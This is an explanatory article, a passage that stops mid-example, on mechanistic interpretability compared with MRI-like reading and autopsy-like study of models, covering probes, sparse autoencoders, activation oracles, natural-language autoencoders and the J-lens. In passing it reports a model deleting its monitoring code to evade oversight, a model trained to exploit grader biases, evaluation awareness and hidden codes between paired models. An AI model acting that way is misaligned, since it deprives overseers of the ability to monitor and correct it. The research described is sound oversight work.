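# Mechanistic interpretability compared with MRI-style and autopsy-style study of AI models

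## What do "MRI", "autopsy" and "mechanistic" mean when applied to an AI model?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to work out, step by step, how a trained neural network turns its input into its output, and to test the proposed steps by experiment. The field exists because nobody writes the inner workings of a modern AI system by hand. Engineers choose a design, training data and a training procedure. The procedure then adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, but the engineers are left without an explanation of what those numbers do. Researchers often describe their work in medical terms. Some speak of an MRI or brain scan that would show what happens in a model while it runs. Others speak of dissection, forensics or autopsy, meaning either examining the stored numbers or investigating something a model has already done. These terms overlap,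 and more than one can apply to the same research.

### Weights, activations and features

A large language model, which powers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that predicts text. Its *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. They start out random. During training, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), the model predicts the next word of a text trillions of times, and after each attempt a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct answer slightly more likely. Once training ends, the weights do not change, whatever a user asks. Will Douglas Heaven, in MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026), estimates that the weights of a medium-sized model, printed on paper in 14-point type, would cover most of San Francisco.

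*Activations* are the numbers the network computes from those weights and a particular input. The text comes in as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network swaps each token for a list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*, often many dozens of them. In its simplest form a layer multiplies the incoming vector *h* by a grid of weights *W*, adds a further set of weights *b*, and applies a simple function *f* to each of the resulting numbers:

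*h′ = f(Wh + b)*

Here *W* and *b* are weights, while *h* and *h′* are activations. Each number in *h′* is the output of one *neuron*. The function *f* typically turns negative numbers into zero or something close to it. Without a step like this, a stack of layers could do no more than a single multiplication. Nearly all language models also have an "attention" step in each layer, which lets the vector at one token use information from earlier tokens' vectors. After the last layer, the network converts its final vector into a probability for every possible next token. One complete computation from the input to those probabilities is a *forward pass*. To write a paragraph, the model runs a new forward pass for every token, each time with the latest token added to the input.

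Anyone who has the model can inspect all of its weights and activations. Quanta Magazine compares the weights to a perfect map of a person's brain, and the activations to readings from an electrode on each neuron. Neuroscientists have nothing comparable, but the numbers alone do not explain how the model works.

A single neuron is rarely a meaningful unit. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers studying image-recognition networks found neurons that responded to cars or to wheels, and showed how the car neuron drew on the wheel neurons. But when researchers at Anthropic first looked inside language models, they found only a few neurons with a clear meaning, and the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts, as the company's CEO, Dario Amodei, recalls in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions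 or patterns in the activations that represent something a person can name. A feature may involve many neurons, each to a small degree.

The usual explanation for the jumble is *superposition*, in which the network packs more features into a layer than the layer has neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons, whose activation vectors are points on a plane, can store three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Each feature's reading is how far the activation vector extends along that feature's direction. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and a function that turns negatives into zero removes the two false readings. When the first two features are present together at strength 1, each reads ½ instead of 1. The packing therefore does little harm as long as features seldom occur together, and most concepts are absent from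 most sentences. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer can hold many more features than it has neurons.

The amount of packing in real models is less certain. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and guesses that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a survey by researchers from more than a dozen institutions, still calls superposition a hypothesis.

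Features affect one another through the weights. A *circuit* is a set of features and the connections through which they carry out a computation. Amodei gives the example of the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".

### The kinds of study

The Dallas question also illustrates the difference between these kinds of study. In an *MRI-style reading*, a researcher could measure the activations while the model processes the question and find the Texas feature among them, even though the word "Texas" doesn't appear in the prompt. This would show that the model represents Texas at that moment, but not whether the answer depends on it, since Texas might be an association that plays no part in producing "Austin". To find out, a researcher has to delete the Texas activation,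 or replace it with the matching activation from a question about another state, and see whether the answer changes accordingly. *Mechanistic interpretability* looks for such causal steps and tests them by intervention.

Suppose the model told a customer last week that the capital was Houston. Someone might retrieve the conversation record, rerun the prompt, reword it, and try to find out what led to the mistake. Someone else might search the model's stored weights for signs of what training put there, without ever running the model. "Autopsy" can describe either activity, though the two have little in common except that both happen afterwards.

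No standard text compares these kinds of study, so any definitions have to be provisional. Four questions are mostly enough to tell the kinds apart.

| Kind of study | What does the researcher examine? | When? | Does the researcher intervene? | What question does the study answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI-style reading | Activations | While the model runs | No, measurement is enough | What does the model represent, or what state is it in? |
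| Mechanistic interpretability | Activations and the connections between them | While the model runs, usually many times over | Yes, by deleting or replacing activations | By what causal steps does the model produce this behaviour? |
| Autopsy of the weights | Stored weights and the training record | After training, with no need to run the model | Usually not | What did training leave in the network? |
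| Autopsy of an incident | The record of a past run and its circumstances | After the model has misbehaved | Yes, by running it again with one thing changed | Why did the model act as it did? |

These approaches share most of their tools but support different conclusions. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read one chosen property from the activations. An engineer can use it as an alarm on a running model, and a mechanistic researcher can use the same probe to decide where to intervene. A probe that detects Texas with perfect accuracy is good evidence that the activations contain that information, but weak evidence about what the network does with it.

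The meaning of "mechanistic" is disputed. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) count four uses of the word in *Mechanistic?*. The narrow technical use requires a claim about causes, while the broad one covers any exploration of a model's internals. The other two uses are cultural and refer either to a particular research community, which grew up alongside an older one in language processing, or to interpretability research as a whole. Under the broad technical use, an MRI-style reading already counts as mechanistic, so it could not be contrasted with mechanistic interpretability.

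*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a stricter definition, reserving the term for explanations with four properties. They must be about the model itself; "ontic", meaning they refer to things really present in the network rather than to stories that merely help a person predict it; causal-mechanistic, meaning they follow the process from end to end; and falsifiable, meaning an experiment could show them to be wrong. This definition deliberately excludes "concept-based" interpretability, which starts with a concept such as honesty and looks for where a network represents it. Sharkey and colleagues, by contrast, discuss concept-based work in their survey of mechanistic interpretability, alongside reverse engineering, which involves taking a network apart to find out what each part does. The narrower definition seems more useful for comparing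 methods, if only because readers can use it to decide what evidence to ask for, but plenty of published work described as mechanistic would not meet it.

### X-rays, MRIs and brain scans

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, was already comparing interpretability to a scan in August 2023. In the interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what it would look like to have solved the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. Amodei answered that the job would be much easier with an oracle that could scan a model and predict how it would behave in every situation. He said mechanistic interpretability was the closest thing to such an oracle, though nowhere near up to the task yet. He called it "more like an X-ray of the model than modification of the model", meaning that it assesses the model rather than intervening in it.

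Mechanistic research also intervenes on models, but Amodei had in mind a different kind of intervention, the training that developers use to change a model's behaviour permanently. A researcher who deletes an activation during an experiment changes only that run, not the model's weights. In the interview, Amodei compared training methods to a training set and the X-ray to a test set, the data that a developer holds back to check whether a model has really learned something. The comparison explains why he warned that developers should never train a model to look good on the X-ray. Once a model has been trained to pass a test, the test no longer works as a check.

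Patel was not persuaded. He argued that researchers could study restaurants, tourism and baking and still not know whether a recession was coming, and he asked why understanding a few small circuits should reveal a model's fundamental goals. Amodei replied that the aim was not to understand every detail, and he compared it to an MRI, which can show broad features of a brain. He said a person's MRI can be used to predict better than chance whether that person is a psychopath, and he told the story of a neuroscientist who studied such scans and found the signs in his own. The AI equivalent of a psychopath would be a model that is charming on the surface but has very different goals underneath.

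The psychopath example is purely MRI-style reading because it identifies a pattern that goes along with a trait without explaining how one produces the other. Patel asked whether it could be enough that "these MRIs of the model correlate with being bad", or whether one needed something closer to a mathematical proof. Amodei did not offer a proof, but he agreed that correlation was not enough. He said researchers should not simply collect brain scans of dangerous models and compare them with other scans, because the point of mechanistic interpretability is to study the "underlying principles and circuits". In his view, broad conclusions have to rest on many specific discoveries at the lowest level of detail.

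Amodei did not spell out the reason for this position, but there is a good one. A scan that separates known dangerous models from known safe ones will work on the next model only if that model is dangerous in the same way. Someone who knows which circuit produces the dangerous behaviour, and how, has at least some basis for judging whether it will be.

Two months later, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) took the scanner comparison more literally and drew nearly the opposite lesson. Their paper, *Representation Engineering*, introduced Linear Artificial Tomography, or a "LAT scan", which they modelled on neuroimaging. As in a brain-imaging study, the researchers design a stimulus and a task, such as asking the model to consider how honest a passage is. They then record the activations and fit a simple linear model to find the direction in which the activations differ. A later survey, *Representation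 Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), describes the scan as a foundational technique for this kind of reading.

Zou and colleagues justified the approach with a division inside neuroscience. The "Sherringtonian" view explains thought by the connections between individual neurons, and they place mechanistic interpretability on that side. They prefer the "Hopfieldian" view, which explains thought by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. They argued that finding circuits takes too much manual effort, and that circuits could probably never explain a network fully, since some networks keep working after researchers remove entire layers. This last inference looks too strong. Such robustness shows that no single path is indispensable, but redundant paths are still mechanisms. Redundancy does make mechanisms hard to study, and Quanta Magazine describes cases in which researchers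 switched off one part of a model and other parts took over its function. Zou and colleagues also went beyond scanning, and much of their paper is about altering the representations they had found in order to control what a model does.

By April 2025, an MRI for AI models had become the stated goal. Amodei opened *The Urgency of Interpretability* by saying that the field had spent years trying to build "the analogue of a highly precise and accurate MRI", and he hoped for a "brain scan" that would probably catch a wide range of faults before a company deploys its most capable systems. Developers would scan a model, train it further and scan it again, as a doctor scans a patient before and after prescribing a drug. He was willing to bet that this would be possible within five to ten years. The comparison also covered more than it had in 2023. It now included features, circuits and the deliberate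 boosting of a feature to change a model's behaviour. Hospital scanners do not change the brain in this way, and Amodei himself likened boosting to zapping a precise part of someone's brain.

Heaven's feature for MIT Technology Review, "The new biologists", shows how settled this usage has become. Heaven calls the weights a model's skeleton, likens the activations to electrical or chemical signals in a brain, and compares mechanistic interpretability to "running an MRI on a model as it carries out a task". The article contrasts this with chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second model reads the working notes that a reasoning model writes before it answers. Heaven compares that to listening in on an internal monologue. For a general reader in 2026, then, "MRI" and "mechanistic interpretability" mean much the same thing, so readers have to look at the experiment to tell whether a particular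 result is a reading or a mechanism.

### The two autopsies

The autopsy metaphor has no comparable history. Heaven writes about language models as if they were aliens, and ends with one "splayed open" under probes and microscopes. The scene is close to an autopsy, but the article never uses the word, and the model is still running and producing notes. *Neural networks and the human body*, a researcher's blog post, compares mechanistic interpretability with the history of medicine at some length. It mentions humours, vestigial organs and lobotomies, but neither autopsies nor MRIs. Researchers who do the work that "autopsy" would describe mostly use other names for it.

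One such name for studying the stored weights is dissection. *Classifying the classifier* (2020), whose subtitle includes the phrase "dissecting the weight space", trained a second network, a "meta-classifier", on the weights of a very large number of trained networks, so that it could tell from an unfamiliar network's weights how that network had been trained. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) used a similar approach to predict how accurate a network would be. It assembled 120,000 small image-recognition networks and found that it could predict a network's accuracy surprisingly well from the weights alone, without showing the network any images.

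*Weight Oracles* (2026) extends the approach to plain language, using language models that answer questions about another network from its weights. Some questions are basic, such as whether the network has been trained at all, while others are closer to what a pathologist would ask, such as whether the weights suggest a shortcut that bypasses normal processing for certain inputs. Studies like these remain uncommon, and Sharkey and colleagues observe that interpretability research has mostly focused on activations rather than weights.

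The usual word for investigating incidents is "forensics". *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, defines "model forensics" as the investigation that follows once a company has caught its model doing something alarming. The post's example is a model that deletes the code meant to monitor it. A simple filter on destructive commands would be enough if the model was confused, perhaps while trying to make the system faster, but a model evading oversight on purpose would get around the filter. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper on the same problem, starts from the premise that behaviour alone cannot show whether the model was confused or evading oversight.

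Developers already carry out such investigations. In September 2026, Anthropic published an investigation of a series of cybersecurity incidents involving its Claude models. The causes it identified included a tendency to disregard or misread evidence that the model was on the real internet.

Unlike a pathologist, someone investigating an incident can still test the subject, because the weights that produced the incident still exist. If the company saved the transcript and the state of the files, the investigator can put the model back in the same situation, change one detail and see what it does. An autopsy of an incident can therefore provide evidence about causes even if nobody examines the model's activations. An autopsy of the weights involves no such replay. It finds general properties of the network, which may or may not have contributed to a particular incident.

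## What can be read from a model while it runs?

The hard part of an MRI-style reading is turning thousands of activations into a statement that a person can understand and check. The older tools, probes and sparse autoencoders, produce numbers, while several newer ones produce text, which is easier to read but harder to check.

### Probes

To build a probe for harmful requests, say, a researcher collects example texts, labels each "yes" or "no", runs the model on them and records the activation vector *x* at a chosen layer and token. The most common kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in *x* by a weight and adds up the results, together with a constant *b*:

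*score = w · x + b*

A sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), converts the score into a probability. Suppose the activation has only two numbers, with *w* = (1, −1) and *b* = 0. An activation of (3, 1) then scores 3 − 1 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88, while (1, 3) scores −2, which gives 0.12. Training leaves the model under study unchanged and adjusts only *w* and *b*, until the "yes" examples get high probabilities and the "no" examples get low ones.

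Probes are simple, but they can work very well. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of probes for harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 unfamiliar ones. Some of the new prompts hid a harmful request inside a jailbreak (text meant to get a model to ignore its safety training) that was not in the training data. Others looked alarming but were harmless, such as a request to repeat a nasty sentence in capital letters. The linear probe scored a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one 99.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

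Even that figure doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful and the alarm misfires on 1% of the harmless ones, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every harmful prompt. Probes can also go out of date when a developer trains the model further. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that probes on small models fell to roughly chance level within 1,500 further training steps. The activations still contained the information, but in shifted directions, and a simple realignment of old and new activations restored the probes.

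### Sparse autoencoders

A probe only finds what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels and is supposed to turn up features that nobody anticipated. It is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

*x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + c*

Each *d* is a direction of length 1, and *c* is a constant vector. Each *f* is zero or positive and gives the strength of one feature. The network computes these strengths from *x*, and training adjusts both the strengths and the dictionary to reduce a loss:

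*loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)*

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on total feature activity, scaled by λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could reconstruct activations well by switching on many features at once, and the result would be no easier to interpret than the original numbers.

A small example shows how the penalty favours using fewer features. If *x* = (3, 4), *c* = 0 and the dictionary contains the direction (0.6, 0.8), a single feature at strength 5 reproduces *x* exactly. Two features along the axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), also reproduce it exactly, at strengths of 3 and 4. With λ = 1, the penalty is 5 for the single feature and 7 for the pair. Over many activations, training therefore moves the dictionary towards directions that can each reproduce much of an activation alone.

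The same arithmetic explains two weaknesses. Lowering the single feature from 5 to 4.5 adds 0.25 to the squared error but cuts the penalty by 0.5, so the autoencoder systematically underestimates how strong features are. Researchers have designed variants to reduce such side effects, including the "gated" version that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues introduced in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. The second weakness is harder to fix. If the model has two separate features that often occur together, merging them into one still gives a lower total of error and penalty than keeping them apart, so the description with the lowest total may not match the features the model uses.

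The features also come without names, so a researcher has to look at the passages that activate a feature most strongly and guess what they have in common. A language model can automate this, and researchers can check its guess by having it use its description to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new passages. Early results were encouraging. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer language model, and much of the field spent the next year or two working on scaling up the method.

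### DeepMind's comparison

Smith and colleagues had good reason to expect sparse autoencoders to beat plain probes at recognising harmful intent. A plain probe can use every number in the activation, so it can fit accidental patterns in its training data. If an autoencoder's dictionary held the concepts the model uses, a probe limited to a few of them should avoid those patterns and work better on unfamiliar prompts.

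The opposite happened. Probes that used a single feature could not fit even the training examples. Probes that used about 20 features did well on prompts resembling the training data but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, where the plain probe was nearly perfect. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Plain probes trained on the reconstruction *x̂* instead of the original *x* scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information.

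Sparse autoencoders did help find faults in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a plain probe might have learned to detect punctuation instead of harm. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before the comparison, so the plain probes' success was partly due to the autoencoders.

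DeepMind's team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as one tool among others. They thought the method was unlikely to transform interpretability and suspected that the field had over-invested in it. The team said that their results on one task, probing, would not have been enough to justify the decision, but other groups had found much the same. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of probe across many datasets and found no consistent advantage for autoencoders. The researchers could also find faults in datasets by simpler means. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they had built a strong enough alternative. Smith and colleagues mention one exception, a study of biology-related misuse in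 which autoencoder features had a slight edge.

Work on sparse autoencoders has continued since then. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), published in June, calls them "a valuable tool" and presents a new variant. Neuronpedia (2026), a public website for exploring the insides of models, released more sparse autoencoders the same month. They are now useful mostly for exploration, where a list of unexpected features can suggest what to investigate. A plain probe needs fewer resources and is usually better for detecting a property that someone can already name and label.

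### Activation oracles

Even with a good dictionary, a person still has to interpret a list of features, a problem that Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also describes. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) give it a prompt containing a layer number, a row of placeholder symbols and a question, such as whether a text is positive in tone. At each placeholder, they scale a recorded activation to the size of the oracle's own activation and add the two together. The oracle then replies in ordinary language.

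Training requires questions with known answers, and Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples from three sources. Some came from conversations in which the assistant had hidden instructions to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the questions were about that behaviour. Others were yes-or-no questions made from existing classification datasets. The rest required the oracle to predict the words just before or after the recorded stretch of text, which needs no human labels.

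The researchers then tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. One test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each of which hints at a secret word but never states it. The word wasn't in the prompt either, so an oracle couldn't succeed by copying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on the model's internals. In another test, the researchers trained models on biographies of fictional people and gave the oracle only the activations from a sentence stating a person's name. The oracle correctly answered questions about details such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked directly, the open models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly.

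So an oracle can beat competing methods and still be wrong most of the time, and it doesn't indicate when it might be wrong because its training doesn't teach it to express uncertainty. Even a correct answer can mislead because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. The planted secrets rule this out, but most everyday questions don't.

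### Natural-language autoencoders

The wording of a question can also influence an oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that small changes in phrasing moved their own oracles' scores by as much as 10%. Their alternative asks no question at all. A *natural-language autoencoder* consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer, *V*, turns an activation *h* into a short text, and the reconstructor, *R*, turns the text back into an activation. Training reduces the average error of the round trip:

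*loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²*

The reconstructor sees only the text, so a good reconstruction means that the text carries much of the information in the activation. However, the formula does not require readable English, and in some early runs the text became gibberish while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore begin with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarizes what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.

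After that, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation and receives a higher reward for those that help the reconstructor get closer to the original. The reconstructor trains at the same time to make better use of the descriptions. Researchers measure progress by the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. The supervised stage typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders in the paper reach 0.6 to 0.8.

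A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the description is true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added other checks. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions were hardly any worse, which suggests that the two models had not invented a secret code. The descriptions also got better during training at revealing facts that the researchers already knew from the context.

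A harder case is evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation of its situation as a test. There is no known answer to check the readings against, so the researchers changed things that should affect them. When they strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, the descriptions mentioned tests more or less often, as expected. When they rewrote the tests to look more like real use, mentions stayed level or fell on all eleven tests. The method flagged only 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing tests. But on one blackmail scenario, it missed suspicions that the model had stated openly, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. The researchers conclude that the readings are good for comparing conditions but not for estimating how strongly a model suspects a test.

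The descriptions have also helped explain why a model behaved oddly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deliberately corrupted a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 and asked AI agents to find the cause of its odd behavior. The model had been trained to exploit known biases in the system that graded its answers, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. Agents with a natural-language autoencoder could discover this motive without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They revealed features for individual quirks, including the chocolate, but not the motive that connected them.

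### Can the descriptions be trusted?

Many individual statements in the descriptions are false. When the input was a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that appear once. These findings concern statements about the input text, which anyone can check. It is much harder to establish whether they also hold for statements about what the model is "thinking".

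*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the fault lies in the training objective. A text can pick out an activation without describing it correctly, much as a nickname can identify a person without being accurate. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Blank et al., 2026) cites an example from a similar system that Chalnev developed independently. That system's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but plain linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

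Dingeto tested the objection on a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B, replacing one specific claim at a time with a false alternative and checking whether the reconstruction got worse. It got worse for only about 2% of the claims. That figure is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a control where a topic was known to be present, the test detected it only 28% of the time. Still, the descriptions seem to score well because they get the gist right, so a good score is weak evidence that any one detail is true. In artificial settings where Dingeto knew the whole truth, the two models did develop private codes, using false wording that only their own reconstructor could interpret. This doesn't contradict the French translations, which test for a code hidden in a description's style but preserve any false claims.

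Some of these problems can be reduced. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made the descriptions substantially more accurate by adding a short final stage of training in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Using the same rewards and penalties throughout training, however, made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. All of their measures improved over the first 100 training steps. Later, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying the period of a book or the method behind a mathematical answer. This is the most direct evidence so far that better reconstruction does not always make the descriptions more useful.

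Natural-language autoencoders are also limited by the computation they require. For each activation, a probe needs one multiplication, whereas an autoencoder writes about 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. For now, the descriptions are best treated as leads to follow up by other means, as their inventors recommend.

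### The J-space

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers reported a cheaper way to get words out of activations. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from a question about cause and effect: if an activation in a middle layer changed slightly, which words would the model become more likely to say, now or later? The answer depends on the text, so they average it over about 1,000 prompts and over all later positions in each. The result for each layer is a grid of numbers, *J*, which gives the average effect of small changes in that layer's activations on the activations of the last layer. To read an activation *h*, they multiply it by *J* and then apply the step by which the model normally turns its last activation vector into a score for every token:

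*scores = W · norm(J h)*

Here *W* is the model's own output grid and *norm* is its usual rescaling. Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends, on average, to make the model say. This method is called the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a grid of effects. An older method, the logit lens, skips *J* and applies the output step directly, which works in late layers but much less well in earlier ones.

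For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

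The *J-space* is the part of the activations that a small number of these word directions, usually no more than 25, can combine to form. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. The paper's main result is that this small part has a special role in the model's answers and reasoning. The researchers split the model's representation of a concept into a J-space part, typically 6% to 7% of the variation, and the remainder. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and tried to replace its choice with another. Swapping the J-space part brought the replacement into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 5%. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but largely failed at multi-step reasoning.

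The authors compare this to the global workspace theory of consciousness, in which a small amount of information becomes available to many processes in the brain at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences. In an invited commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache see several close similarities with the human workspace.

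Neel Nanda, a co-author of DeepMind's study of sparse autoencoders, reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* accepts the evidence that models store intermediate results in this way, but treats the lens as a rough approximation that will miss some concepts and wrongly report others. It adds that the lens finds a model's variables but not its algorithms. Nanda's group reproduced some of the findings on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. On some prompts, though, swapping the final answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step, so it is less clear that the model was reasoning in two stages there. Another replication attempt, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, found the new lens worse than the old one. It used at most 150 text sequences instead of about 1,000, and a much older and smaller model, so it provides little evidence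 about current systems.

The researchers acknowledge that the lens has limits. It has one direction per token, so a concept such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Some of its lists also make no sense to a human reader. A blank reading can also be misleading. When Claude continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in the right places, which requires tracking their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. They appeared only when the researchers asked a question that depended on the count.

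### Present but unused

As with the Texas feature, even an accurate reading doesn't show that the model uses the information. The earlier probe, with *w* = (1, −1), gives a probability of 0.88 for the activation (3, 1) and 0.12 for (1, 3). If the network's next layer only adds the two numbers, it computes 4 both times, so the difference the probe detects has no effect on what the network does next.

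Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in a real model. When they showed Claude passages in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. After they swapped it for "French" inside the model, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The lens reading was correct for both tasks, but only the answer about the author depended on what the lens had read. To continue the text, the model evidently relied on other information about the language.

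Reading why a model gave a particular answer is harder still. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they tried to tell from a natural-language autoencoder's description whether the mark had misled it. Their improvements to the method and longer training made little difference. They suggest this may be because activations contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. They had to remove the mark and run the model again to find out whether it had caused the mistake.

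## How do researchers get from a reading to a mechanism?

To learn how a network produces an answer, researchers can keep the prompt fixed, change an activation, and see what happens to the output. One such change can show that the activation matters. To describe the mechanism, researchers also need to find what the activation acts on and how each step leads to the next, up to the answer.

### What makes an explanation mechanistic

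*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, sets four conditions for a mechanistic explanation. One is that it must be *model-level*, meaning that it covers only the network that turns a sequence of tokens into probabilities for the next one. A chatbot also includes software that picks a token from those probabilities, feeds it back into the network and may run searches or other tools. Explaining an answer by reading the chatbot's written reasoning doesn't meet this condition, because it explains the whole system.

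The *ontic* condition excludes a rule of thumb such as "the model gets wordier when it is unsure", which may predict answers well without referring to anything inside the model. The *causal-mechanistic* condition excludes mere correlations, such as ice cream sales rising with temperature. It also excludes statements of purpose, such as "the heart is for pumping blood", which don't explain how it pumps. The claim that a "Texas" feature leads the model to "Austin" is *falsifiable* because it predicts that replacing the feature will change the answer.

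These conditions require more than correct predictions. One program might add two numbers by counting up and another by looking up the sum in a table, and the two would always give the same answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the network's.

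The philosophers Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that keeping AI safe in unfamiliar situations takes functional understanding, which means knowing how a system's parts work together to produce its behaviour. Most methods for explaining AI give narrower information, such as which part of a picture most affected its classification. One of their examples is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label would not explain why it counted for more than the apple. Researchers found the explanation inside the model, in neurons that respond both to images and to written words. Anyone who knows about those neurons can expect the same mistake with other labels.

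Researchers can sometimes check their understanding of a mechanism by rebuilding it. Kästner and Crook describe work on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in which a group of neurons across five layers detects curves. The researchers concluded that these neurons combine simple edge detectors into lines, and lines into curves. One researcher then set the weights of a new curve detector by hand to work the same way, and it responded to test images much as the original did.

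Kästner and Crook concede that such research is slow and expensive, and perhaps worthwhile only where a failure would be serious. But they argue that nobody has to examine every weight, since the same patterns recur throughout a network, and that findings about one model may carry over to others. The CLIP case supports a smaller claim than theirs, because researchers understood one part of the model well enough to predict one kind of failure without knowing how the whole worked. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how his team at Google DeepMind moved away from ambitious reverse engineering, towards work that it can test on safety problems in today's models.

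### Deleting an activation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adopt three tests from Harding's earlier work for whether an activation represents a property. The activation must carry *information* about the property, so that a probe can recover it. This is the only one of the three conditions that a probe tests. The model must also *use* that information, so that removing it makes the model worse at its task. Finally, *misrepresentation* must be possible. If a researcher inserts an activation from an input with a different property, the model should respond as if the current input had that property.

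A toy network shows the difference. It has one input, *a*, and two hidden units, *h₁* and *h₂*, that both copy the input. Its output is:

*output = 2·h₁ + 0·h₂*

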